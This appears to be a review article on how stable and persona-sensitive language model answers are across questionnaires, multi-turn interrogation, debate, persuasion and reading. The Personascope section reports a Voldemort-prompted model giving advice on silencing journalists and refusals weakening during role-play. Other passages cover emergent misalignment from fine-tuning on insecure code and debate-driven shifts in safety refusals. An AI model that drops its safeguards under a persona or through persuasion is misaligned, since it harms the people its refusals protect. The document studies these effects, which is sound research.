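Costa and colleagues applied this method to five OpenAI models. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, so a digit was sometimes missing from the list. The researchers gave missing digits the lowest probability on the list. Giving them a probability near zero instead changed R by less than 0.004 and S by less than 0.0001.

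The method depends on the model giving its rating first. If the reply opens with "As a tour guide", or the model reasons before it answers, the first token's probabilities give little information about the rating. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, instead extracted ratings from the written replies, because earlier studies of multiple-choice tasks had found written replies more reliable than first-token probabilities.

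### Results for 15 models

The table lists the models from most to least robust. The third column is the inverse of R, which converts robustness back into points on the 0-to-5 scale.

| Model | Robustness (R) | Average standard deviation, in points | Susceptibility (S), in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.70 | 0.009 | 0.751 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.04 | 0.011 | 0.747 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.73 | 0.036 | 0.809 |
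| GPT-4.1 | 14.48 | 0.069 | 0.821 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.86 | 0.078 | 0.663 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 12.28 | 0.081 | 0.723 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 11.31 | 0.088 | 0.827 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.96 | 0.100 | 1.043 |
| GPT-4o | 9.75 | 0.103 | 0.793 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.59 | 0.218 | 0.667 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.37 | 0.229 | 0.706 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.08 | 0.245 | 0.794 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.33 | 0.300 | 0.915 |
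| Grok 4 | 3.31 | 0.302 | 0.773 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.27 | 0.306 | 0.698 |

If nine of a persona's ten ratings of a question agree and the tenth is one point away, the standard deviation is 0.32. DeepSeek V3's average of 0.31 would result if nearly every combination of persona and question had one such stray rating. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average would result if about 3% of the combinations had one and the rest were unanimous. The real variation is probably less evenly spread, but even the least robust models were fairly steady at this temperature.

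Taking the inverse exaggerates differences between the steadiest models. The two Claude models are almost 16 units of R apart, but less than 0.002 points apart on the questionnaire's scale, and the gap is within the margin of error. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3 differ by only 1.3 units of R, but by 0.09 points on the scale.

Susceptibility varied much less. Gemini 2.5 Flash was clearly the most susceptible, at 1.04. An earlier version of the paper lists Llama 4 Scout as the least susceptible model, but in the current version's appendix GPT-4o Mini is slightly lower, at 0.663 (standard error 0.039) against 0.667 (0.028), so the two are effectively tied. In every model, the spread between personas was more than twice the average spread of one persona's repeated answers, so random variation between runs can't explain most of the persona effect.

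The personas disagreed most about purity. Averaging the appendix values over the 15 models gives a susceptibility of 0.98 for purity, 0.89 for loyalty and 0.86 for authority, but only 0.63 for care and 0.55 for fairness. Part of the difference may come from the limits of the scale. Without a persona, the models' average rating was 1.95 for purity, but 4.11 for care and 4.41 for fairness, which left little room for a persona to raise those two.

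Robustness and susceptibility are nearly uncorrelated across the table's 15 models, with a coefficient of about −0.11. The earlier version, which used rescaled forms of both measures, reported a modest positive correlation of 0.27. Both figures are imprecise because there are so few models. A 95% interval around −0.11 runs from about −0.6 to +0.4, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible.

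### Why a low temperature inflates robustness

Suppose that at temperature 1 a persona has a 60% chance of answering 4 and a 40% chance of answering 3, which gives a standard deviation of 0.49. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results to add up to one. The chances become 98.3% and 1.7%, and the standard deviation falls to 0.13. If every answer followed this pattern, R would rise from 2.0 to 7.7.

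If the chances at temperature 1 were instead 90% and 10%, lowering the temperature to 0.1 would raise R from 3.3 to about 59,000. A model's robustness at 0.1 therefore depends mostly on how often it is almost evenly split between two ratings, because its other answers hardly vary. At temperature 0, R would in theory be infinite for every model.

Temperature can affect susceptibility too. Suppose a second persona has the opposite chances, 40% for a 4 and 60% for a 3. At temperature 1 the two personas average 3.6 and 3.4, a difference of 0.2 points. At 0.1 they average 3.98 and 3.02, a difference of nearly a full point. Raising the temperature therefore reduces the variation between personas in this example, whereas the earlier version of the paper states that higher temperatures increase variation both between and within personas.

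Costa and colleagues run every model at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the comparison fairer. However, their results do not predict how consistent a persona will be in a product that runs at temperature 1. The test also cannot be repeated at 0.1 on models that accept only the default temperature, such as Claude Opus 5.

### Does post-training determine robustness?

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and behave as they want. Costa and colleagues suggest that robustness depends mainly on post-training and susceptibility mainly on pre-training.

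Their evidence is a comparison of model families, meaning groups of models from the same developer. Family accounts for 96.3% of the variation in robustness, while model size has no systematic effect. The published values give the same percentage when robustness is on a logarithmic scale. Sorting the 15 models into six families at random would account for about 36% on average, so the pattern is strong. It also doesn't depend on Claude alone, since family still accounts for about 89% of the variation without the two Claude models.

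This is good evidence that something about the developer matters. However, two models from one company may share pre-training data, architecture, serving software and post-training methods, and the family comparison can't separate these causes. Robustness can also differ greatly within a family. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is almost three times as robust as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The argument about susceptibility is weaker. Costa and colleagues report that susceptibility varies little between models, shows no pattern by model family and rises only mildly with size within families. They attribute this to pre-training because developers train their models on similar text. But model family accounts for about 54% of the variation in the published susceptibility values. That is not statistically distinguishable from the 36% expected by chance, though a moderate family effect would be easy to miss with 15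 models.

A direct test would post-train copies of one pre-trained model in different ways and give each copy the same questionnaire. If Costa and colleagues are right, robustness should vary widely between the copies and susceptibility should hardly change. A second experiment would vary the pre-training text and keep the post-training the same. Models without post-training are poor subjects because they may continue the questionnaire as text instead of answering it in character.

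In the closest available experiment, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) briefly trained finished models further (fine-tuned them) on insecure computer code. This can produce emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly on requests unrelated to code. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies on secure code. They then repeated the moral questionnaire with the same 100 personas at the same temperature.

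Across four model families, fine-tuning on insecure code lowered robustness and raised susceptibility. The drop in robustness fits the original claim. The rise in susceptibility shows that pre-training does not permanently set a model's susceptibility, since later training can change it considerably.

In a fifth model, DeepSeek V3.1, robustness fell from 4.08 to 2.63 after training on secure code and to 2.66 after insecure code, while susceptibility rose only from 0.79 to 0.84 and 0.88. These scores seem to fit the original claim better, but susceptibility can stay fairly steady even when the answers change a lot, because the personas' averages can't differ much when nearly all the answers are the same. After training on insecure code, 75% of the model's ratings were 5, up from 32% before. Costa and Vicente left this model out of their main analysis because both fine-tuned versions answered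 most open-ended questions with code.

The harmless training reduced DeepSeek's robustness as much as the harmful training did, so a drop in R alone is not a sign of misalignment. A small fine-tuning set also doesn't closely resemble a developer's full post-training. The experiment shows that later training can change both measures, but it doesn't identify what made Claude so robust.

Costa and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for Claude, based on Anthropic's use of Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises its own answers against a set of written principles. They conjecture that this method teaches the model how people with different values would reason, and so gives it a more accurate idea of each persona. Claude's middling susceptibility is consistent with this, because its personas differ from one another. But Claude may instead put almost all its probability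 on one rating, which at a temperature of 0.1 would produce nearly identical answers whether or not the rating suits the persona.

### High susceptibility may be faithful role-play

Because the prompt tells the model to answer as somebody else, a high "susceptibility" score may reflect good role-playing rather than a weakness.

Some of the differences are easy to defend. Averaged across models, the traditionalist with firm views about Christmas scored 4.58 on authority, and the Galatasaray fan scored 4.74 on loyalty. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) reports that political personas also matched human psychology, with conservative ones putting more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberal ones on care and fairness.

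Other differences look more like stereotypes. One persona is "a skeptical statistician" who worries about people misinterpreting a technique for simplifying data. The models averaged 1.02 on purity, 1.64 on authority and 2.91 on care when they answered as this character. Their average on care was 4.11 without a persona, yet the statistician's description doesn't suggest a lack of concern for suffering.

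A high S could also mean that a model is exaggerating. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a personality questionnaire with 1,144 detailed personas, each assigned a low, neutral or high level of five traits. They used a rank correlation to measure fidelity, or how closely the answers followed the assigned levels. They measured the gap between the high and low groups with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within them. Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a d above 6, and Qwen3-32B reached 13.7. Psychologists usually find values of about 0.1 to 0.5 when they compare the personalities of different groups of people, and they describe 2 as "huge".

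That comparison overstates the problem, because the personas were assigned high or low levels of the trait being measured. If researchers sorted real people by their scores on a normally distributed trait and compared the top third with the bottom third, d would be about 4. The most faithful models still exceed this, so they probably do turn personas into caricatures, though less than the usual human figures suggest.

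Costa and Vicente's fine-tuned models show how exaggeration raises S. After harmful training, the models chose the ends of the scale more often when they answered in character. If half the personas answer 2 and the other half 4, S is 1. If the same two groups answer 0 and 5 instead, S rises to 2.5. The researchers also examined the internal activity that different personas produced in one model, Qwen3-235B. At the final layer, the personas effectively varied in 10.5% fewer independent directions than in the original model.

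Costa and colleagues did not collect answers from real people who fit the descriptions, which researchers would need to find out whether a susceptibility of 0.66 or 1.04 is closer to the truth. They also used one wording for each persona and always listed the ratings from 0 to 5, so S may include some effects of phrasing, and R covers only exact repetition in a new conversation.

Jung and colleagues gave this questionnaire and two others, on sexism and racism, to 17 models without personas and varied the format. Small changes of wording had a modest effect, but reversing the order of the answer options made the models much less consistent. The models' moral scores also did not align with the advice they gave on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance to a manager. Personas may behave differently, but a high authority score is weak evidence that a persona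 would advise someone to obey their boss.

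## Whether an assigned persona gives the same answers later

The moral questionnaire measured robustness by asking a persona the same question ten times, each in a new conversation. Many applications need a persona to stay consistent for longer. A simulated patient may have to answer fifty questions from a medical student, and a researcher may want to interview the same simulated voter again a week later. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations by questioning persona agents over many turns and then repeating the opening questions.

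PICON takes its method from a declassified 1954 CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. Interrogators asked linked questions about the details of a suspect's life, confronted the suspect with facts from other sources, and asked for the same story several times. PICON applies these techniques to factual claims, such as a persona's age, job and home town. It leaves out values and preferences because people often hold ones that seem to conflict. Its scores therefore measure whether an agent remains the same character, but not whether that character keeps the same political or moral positions.

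### The three stages of the interrogation

The ten questions in the first stage come from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and cover topics such as year of birth, main occupation and number of children.

In the second stage, GPT-5 asks 40 follow-up questions, each based on what the agent has already said. For example, an agent might say it is a full-time professor and taught CS 161 at Berkeley last semester. GPT-5.1 picks out the claims that a web search can check, such as that Berkeley offers this course. GPT-5 runs the search and asks the agent to confirm that the result is the course it meant. If the agent later says its position is part-time, it has contradicted itself.

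The third stage repeats the ten opening questions in the same conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judges the whole transcript. On 200 turns that people had also labelled, its agreement with them was 0.83, and their agreement with each other was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### The measures and the comparison groups

The internal consistency score is the harmonic mean of two rates, 2ab/(a + b). Cooperativeness, a, is the share of turns in which the agent gives a substantive reply. The non-contradiction rate, b, is the share of turns that do not conflict with anything the agent said earlier. The score is low if either rate is low, so an agent can't earn a high score by refusing to answer.

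External consistency combines, in the same way, the share of turns that contain a checkable claim and the share of confirmed claims that the search did not refute. Retest consistency is the share of the ten opening questions that get an equivalent answer when repeated at the end.

Kim and colleagues compared eight groups of ten personas with 63 people who answered the same questions in a chat window. The researchers recruited these people through personal contacts because crowdsourcing sites can attract AI-generated answers. As a result, most participants were in their 20s to 40s, and Koreans were overrepresented. One group of personas came from the commercial service Character.ai and played real public figures. Two more groups used OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM, which their developers fine-tuned for role-play. The other five used systems that give a description or stored facts to an ordinary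 model, in this case Gemini 3 Flash.

The table gives the average scores, including those from a further test in a new session.

| Group | Internal | External | Retest, same conversation | New session, temperature 1 | New session, greedy decoding, shuffled questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |
| Nemotron | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
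| Human Simulacra | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Character.ai | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.55 | not tested |
| DeepPersona | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

No system matched the human participants on all three main measures, though some beat them on one. Consistent LLM contradicted itself in only about 4% of turns, less often than the human participants. Its internal score was low because only 20% of its replies were substantive, and many of the rest were unrelated to the question. It had scored highly on earlier tests that measured only contradictions.

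Some contradictions appear only when three statements are read together, because any two of them are compatible. For example, one persona named its spouse, said that this person had died in 2004, and later said that the marriage certificate was dated 2018.

External consistency is harder to interpret because a high score partly reflects how many checkable claims a speaker makes. The human participants scored only 0.66 because about half of their turns contained nothing that a web search could check. Character.ai scored higher because it made more checkable claims, even though the search refuted more of them.

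Small differences between the systems may also be due to chance. When Kim and colleagues drew further samples of ten personas from the Descriptive Persona collection, the average internal score was 0.83 instead of 0.73.

### Asking again in a new session

An agent that repeats its year of birth at the end of a conversation may be copying its earlier answer, which it can still read. Kim and colleagues therefore started a new session, with no record of the first, and asked the ten opening questions again. Agreement with the first session ranged from 0.31 for Consistent LLM to 0.92 for DeepPersona. The researchers did not invite the human participants back, so there is no human score for comparison, though most people would presumably give the same year of birth and number of children a week later.

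The two retest columns show that the earlier conversation helped some systems and harmed others. Descriptive Persona and Twin 2K 500 each scored 0.16 lower in a new session, which suggests that they had relied on their earlier answers. OpenCharacter rose from 0.14 to 0.59 in a new session. Its low score in the first session seems to have been due to the long conversation, which may have led it to give irrelevant replies.

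Incomplete descriptions may explain some of the remaining disagreement. If a persona's description does not mention children, an agent asked about them has to invent an answer, and it may invent a different one next time. In a separate test with a whole session on one topic, Kim and colleagues found that some personas improvised details missing from their profiles and later contradicted them. Personas with broader profiles generally coped better.

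The researchers also tried greedy decoding, which is equivalent to temperature zero. The five systems based on Gemini improved by 0.01 to 0.05. Consistent LLM fell from 0.31 to 0.15 and OpenCharacter from 0.59 to 0.40.

Greedy decoding may not have caused those changes, because the researchers also shuffled the questions in the same runs. The low scores still show that sampling is not the only source of inconsistency. With sampling switched off, the remaining disagreement must come mostly from the order of the questions, with a little from numerical noise. Measuring how much of the original disagreement came from sampling would require a greedy run with the questions in their original order.

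### Two studies that seem to disagree

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, found that personas remained stable between conversations. They told seven models to play a person with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) symptoms, or gave them no persona. They described each persona in three ways: in ordinary sentences, in a reworded version of those sentences, and as ratings on a seven-point scale. They ran each combination 50 times at the model's default settings.

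In each run, the model wrote about a day at work and completed a 12-item ADHD questionnaire with a total score from 0 to 36. Three models that had not seen the persona then rated the written account on an observer's version of the questionnaire. On 20 of these accounts, the three models' average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

The personas' own questionnaire scores averaged 1.2 for low, 18.5 for moderate and 29.0 for high. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues divided the variation in these scores into parts:

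score = overall average + persona effect + model effect + prompt effect + remainder

The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the questionnaire scores, the model for 0.3%, the prompt for 0.5% and the remainder for 6.8%. In the observers' ratings, the persona accounted for 89.5% of the variance and the prompt for 0.6%.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) reached a much less reassuring conclusion in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They gave 29 models two personality questionnaires with 71 statements in total, and used six of the models only in the experiments on reasoning. The models rated each statement from 1 to 5. In the main experiment, the researchers set the temperature to zero, kept earlier questions and answers in the conversation, and shuffled the question order 250 times.

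Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points. Rewriting the statements to suit a language model (for example, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects") did not reduce the variation.

Keeping earlier answers in the conversation made the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. Similarly, in PICON, the earlier conversation helped some systems and harmed others.

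In a set of runs at temperature 0.6, reasoning before answering usually increased the variation. Perplexity, here one divided by the probability of the chosen answer, fell in most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 models but did not change significantly in the DeepSeek models. Where it fell, the models were more certain of each answer after reasoning, but their reasoning led to different answers in different runs. Smolin and Wilder's experiment with repeated reasoning is consistent with this.

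Tosato and colleagues also state that misaligned personas give more variable answers, and suggest that inconsistency might be a warning sign of misalignment. Their detailed results only partly support this. A persona with schizophrenia gave significantly more variable answers than the ordinary assistant, but an antisocial persona did not. Schizophrenia is not a form of misalignment, and a model may vary its answers as part of portraying it.

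### A large share of variance and an unreliable answer

The two findings are compatible because the share of variance due to persona depends on how different the personas are. For example, if two personas average 6 and 30 on a 36-point scale, each average is 12 points from the midpoint, so the variance between the personas is 12² = 144. If repeated scores for each persona have a standard deviation of 4, the variance within each persona is 4² = 16. Persona then accounts for 144/(144 + 16), or 90%, of the total variance.

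If the personas instead average 17 and 19, and each still varies as much, the variance between them is only 1. The persona's share of the total variance then falls to 1/17, or about 6%.

| Personas | Average scores | Standard deviation of repeats | Persona's share of variance | Average gap between two runs of one persona | Chance that one run of each puts them in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
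| Very different | 6 and 30 | 4 | 90% | 4.5 points | almost 100% |
| Similar | 17 and 19 | 4 | 6% | 4.5 points | 64% |

The last two columns assume that the scores follow a normal distribution. One run is an equally unreliable measure of a persona's average in both rows. This hardly matters if a researcher only needs to tell a severe case from a mild one, but a single run is of little use for comparing two moderate voters or finding out whether an argument moved one of them by two points.

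The ADHD personas were about as different as the scale allows, so the persona was likely to have a large share. The prompt also had some substantial effects that its 0.5% share doesn't reflect. The moderate persona averaged 21.1 when ordinary sentences described it and 15.1 when ratings did. The high persona shifted in the opposite direction, from 28.2 with sentences to 30.1 with ratings. The prompt's share includes only effects common to all the personas, so these opposite shifts partly cancel and the rest goes into the remainder.

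The studies also differ in that one analysed total scores and the other single answers. Suppose each of 12 items is scored from 0 to 3 and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, or 17% of its range. The total then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √12, or 1.7 points, which is only 5% of its 36-point range. A persona's total can therefore stay steady while its individual answers change considerably.

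The amounts of variation differ less than the papers' titles suggest. The moderate ADHD persona's questionnaire scores had a standard deviation of 3.99, or 11% of the scale. Tosato and colleagues treat 0.3 points, or 7.5% of their scale, as substantial instability. However, the 11% includes differences between seven models and three prompts. Some models were much steadier, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a standard deviation of 0.80 for the same persona.

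Answers can also be consistent when the persona has little effect on them. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026) created 24 personas by combining gender, income, politics and personality. Using one vision model with 8 billion parameters, they had 50 agents with each persona rate the sentiment of 50 city photographs. On average, 87% of the agents with the same persona gave a photograph the same label. The persona explained less than 1% of the variation in the ratings, and gender had no measurable effect.

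The photographs differ greatly, which makes the persona's share of the variation in answers smaller, just as extreme personas make it larger. The low temperature and fixed random seed also made agreement likely. Even so, agents that reliably agree are of little use as a simulated population if a rich conservative and a poor progressive judge a street in nearly the same way.

### Surveys, essays and conversation

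A persona that gives consistent answers in a questionnaire may be less consistent in other tasks. Reusens and colleagues gave five models personas defined by mood (happy or sad), occupation, personality or politics. The models completed surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, answered single open questions, and took part in short conversations. GPT-4o labelled all the responses except the survey answers, which had their own scoring rules.

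Models were most consistent in surveys, essays and posts, and least consistent when answering single open questions. In conversations and single questions, they were not significantly more consistent about their assigned trait than about unassigned traits. A political persona that stays consistent in a survey might therefore be hard to detect in ordinary chat.

Some of this inconsistency comes from replies that express no political view. One of the open questions was about taste in music, where a political persona has little reason to mention politics. Reusens and colleagues count a neutral reply as a random choice between the possible labels. If five of ten replies are left-wing and five are neutral, the left gets 75% and the right 25%, for an entropy of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The persona would look very inconsistent even though it never expressed a right-wing view.

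Personas were slightly more consistent in conversations than in answers to single questions. The conversations contained only two replies from the persona, and the judge scored both together, so there was more text in which the persona could show. The result therefore does not show that a persona grows stronger over time.

A persona can be expressed less strongly as a conversation gets longer. In a second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had each persona talk for 18 turns with a neutral partner who asked simple questions. Between turns 6 and 18, the personas' questionnaire scores changed by no more than 0.2 points on average, but observers' ratings of the personas' statements fell by 3.5 points for the high persona and 2.4 for the moderate one. For the high persona, GPT-5.1 had the largest drop, at 5.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the smallest, at 1.6.

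One possible reason is that the questionnaire asks about almost the same symptoms as the persona description, so a model can answer by restating its instructions. In an ordinary conversation, it has no reminder of when to show the symptoms. The observers also agreed less as the conversations went on, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Researchers who check a persona only with a questionnaire could miss the decline completely.

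### Three kinds of instability in multiple-choice answers

Some researchers assign personas to models and ask them questions that have a correct answer, for example to test whether a "biologist" does better at biology. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested 41 personas on about 5,000 such questions with five small and medium-sized models. They combined four ways of describing the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures, which gave 48 settings.

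They measured three kinds of instability:

- Accuracy: how far a persona's percentage of correct answers differs, on average, between two settings.
- Ranking: how much a persona's place in the order from best to worst changes.
- Correct questions: how much the set of questions that a persona gets right changes.

The last measure takes the questions that a persona answers correctly in at least one setting and calculates the share that it gets wrong in at least one other. For Qwen2.5 7B, this share was 58%, even though accuracy differed by only about one percentage point between settings.

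The third measure is very strict, because one error in 48 settings removes a question from the stable set. If a model had an independent 98% chance of answering a question correctly in each setting, it would get only 38% of the questions (0.98⁴⁸) right in every setting, so its instability score would be 62%. The measure is useful for comparing models that faced the same settings, but it does not give the chance that a particular answer will change.

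Question format affected stability more than temperature or persona description did. Formats that asked for an explanation were the least stable, which is consistent with Tosato and colleagues' results on reasoning. The best and worst personas also differed between a stable setting and an unstable one. A researcher who used only one format could therefore conclude that a persona improves performance when another format would favour a different persona.

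The results show that an average can stay steady while many individual answers change. The same could happen with opinions, but these questions test knowledge and reasoning, so the results do not measure how often a persona's opinions change.

### What happens inside the model

A model's answers can't show how it represents a persona internally. As a model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for a direction that corresponds to a trait. If a is the list of activations and v is a vector of length one in that direction, the dot product a · v measures how far the activations lie in that direction.

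Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) call such directions persona vectors. Tosato and colleagues, describing that work, say the directions correspond to traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Researchers can use them to monitor personality changes while a model is in use and to predict unintended changes. Researchers can also add a direction to the activations to bring out a persona, which is called activation steering.

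Personascope, a set of tests that Berczi, Kim and colleagues released in June 2026, draws on a persona selection model proposed by Anthropic. In their account, a language model learns from its training text to simulate many characters. A persona is the character currently active, with its goals, beliefs and values, and is distinct from the underlying model. If this is right, changing the active character should change many answers together.

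A model with an internal direction that tracks a character can still give inconsistent answers, and consistent answers are not enough to determine the model's internal state. In Sturgeon and colleagues' work, historical personas changed Llama's answers about its identity much more than they changed its truth-probe readings.

### How deeply a model adopts a persona

Personascope tests how deeply a model adopts a persona, using only the model's answers. Berczi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B the personas of Voldemort, Darth Vader, Stalin and Marie Curie. They scored persona-adoption depth from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model identified as the character, including when the user told it to step out of the role. They also measured value drift, which is how far the model's behaviour moved towards harmful or misaligned answers.

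Researchers gave GPT-4.1 a Voldemort persona in several ways, including 32 biographical examples in the prompt, fine-tuning and a two-sentence system prompt. All of these versions called themselves Voldemort, but they behaved differently. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples refused, while the version with a system prompt gave advice in character.

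| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt: name and instruction to stay in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| System prompt: name only | 0.85 | 0.18 |

In the last two rows, the prompt "You are Lord Voldemort" was enough to make the model adopt the identity, but most of the value drift appeared only when the prompt also told it to answer in character. Three rewordings that kept this instruction gave similar results. A researcher who checks only whether an agent gives the right name could therefore badly misjudge the positions it will state.

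The effect also depends on the model. With the full Voldemort prompt, Llama's adoption depth was 0.96 and Claude's was 0.35. Claude rarely refused the identity questions, but more often answered them as itself. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's character and safety training is the cause, but they did not test this.

Value drift is a narrow measure because it counts only movement towards harm. The Curie persona scored near zero, but it might still have changed the model's views on science funding or religion. The results are also preliminary, because most configurations had only eight samples per question and GPT-4.1 judged every sample. A second judge gave similar scores for the four Voldemort configurations the researchers checked.

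Changing the test questions had a larger effect. In one test of a fine-tuned persona, the score fell from 0.80 to 0.00 when the researchers replaced a leading question with an open one. They now use open questions for their main results.

Personascope also includes a nine-turn conversation to test whether a model's refusals weaken as it stays in character. In one published example, a model playing Voldemort refused to help make a dangerous chemical at turn 3 but gave advice on suppressing the press at turn 9. These were different requests, so the model might have given the advice about the press at turn 3 if asked.

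## Positions before and after debate, persuasion and reading

Geng and colleagues asked models for their position, gave them a discussion to join or a text to read, and then asked the same question again with all of that material still in the conversation. No model had a persona, and only the preceding text changed between the two answers. They repeated the question because if a model refuses one request early in a conversation and grants a different one later, the difference between the requests may explain the change.

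### Ask, do a task, ask again

The task in the middle took one of four forms. In a debate, two models from different families discussed how to respond to a user's question. The prompt told each model that the other would start with an opposing view, and invited it to argue for its own. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's position with a single technique. The researchers took five techniques from studies of how people change their political views:

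- Information: facts, data or research.
- Values: an argument that the position fits moral values the listener already holds.
- Norms: what most people think or do, or what they expect of others.
- Empathy: stories told from the perspective of vulnerable people.
- Elite cues: support from leaders or other high-status people whom the listener respects.

The other two tasks involved no deliberate persuasion. In the reading task, the model read up to 80,000 words of a political text and summarised it. In the research task, an agent received only the title, searched the web for material about the text and summarised what it found. The 14 texts included seven conservative works, such as Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, and seven progressive ones, such as a 2010 speech by Bernie Sanders.

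The debate and persuasion experiments used 30 safety queries and 30 moral dilemmas, each run three times. The safety queries were requests that one model accepted and the other refused. Language models wrote the dilemmas from 39 principles in Michael Sandel's book *Justice*, and the researchers again chose cases where the models disagreed. The reading and research experiments used 51 political topics, including gun control, rent control and the death penalty.

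Geng and colleagues measured positions by having the model choose between a supporting and an opposing statement, rate its agreement from 0 to 100, or take an action. For the action, they either asked what the model would do in a given role or gave it simulated tools. In one task, the model works at a border checkpoint, where it can list the applicants, inspect their documents, and approve or deny entry. GPT-5-mini judged which position the action reflected.

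The ratings needed an adjustment, because a move from 80 to 55 and a move from 20 to 45 are both moves away from the model's first position. The researchers therefore calculated:

shift = s × (second rating − first rating)

Here s is −1 if the first rating was above 50 and +1 if it was below. A model whose rating goes from 80 to 55 gets −1 × (55 − 80), or +25. If its rating goes from 80 to 90, it gets −10, because the rating has moved further from 50.

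### How far the answers moved

The table gives the percentage of stated choices and actions that changed. The persuasion columns show the results for the information technique.

| Model | Debate: stated | Debate: action | Persuasion: stated | Persuasion: action | Reading: stated | Reading: action | Research: stated | Research: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 72.7 | 43.3 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
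| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 27.2 | 37.8 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 24.4 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 37.8 | 25.0 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |

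The detailed results do not always match these averages. Averaged across the 14 texts, GPT-5's stated choices changed by 10.4% after reading, not 13.5%, and Grok 4's actions changed by 32.5%, not 23.3%.

No persuasion technique was most effective for every model. GPT-5 changed the fewest of its stated choices in response to values (60.8%) and the most in response to information (72.7%). Claude 4 Sonnet changed the fewest in response to elite cues (15.1%) and the most in response to empathy (29.3%), while GPT-OSS-120B changed 22.8% to 24.4% whatever the technique. The order also depends on the measure. Information changed more of GPT-5's choices than values did, but it moved the model's ratings less (29.4 points, compared with 35.6). *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), which tested five older or smaller models, also found that the most effective kind of message differed between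 models. Statistics were most effective for GPT-4o-mini on all three sets of questions, and politeness for Mistral 7B.

GPT-5 and Claude each had a different partner, so their rows do not show how the two models respond to the same arguments. Geng and colleagues suggest that Claude often refused the safety queries and so tended to convince its partner that the queries were harmful. In some of its shifts, GPT-5 may therefore have moved towards refusing a request that it should have refused from the start.

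It is also unclear whether more capable models change their stated positions more. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the study's first author, states they often do. But *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. The debates tested four models and the reading task six, which is too few to show which is right.

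### What the percentages mean without a repeat

Geng and colleagues never asked a model the same question twice with nothing in between, so the percentages include answers that would have changed anyway.

A model that chooses its usual side 85% of the time would change about 25% of its answers (2 × 0.85 × 0.15) if it were simply asked the same questions again. Claude changed roughly the same share after debate, so that figure alone doesn't establish whether the debate had any effect.

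GPT-5's result after persuasion is stronger evidence. Repeating a question changes at most half the answers on average, so random variation is unlikely to produce a shift of 72.7%. How the researchers selected questions could explain part of the excess. If a model happened to take its less usual side when they chose a question, it might later return to its usual side whatever its partner argued.

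The ratings have a similar problem. A model might answer 40 half the time and 60 the other half. If its second answer matches its first, the shift is 0. If the answers differ, the shift counts as +20 whether the model moved up or down. The average shift is then +10, even though nothing has influenced the model.

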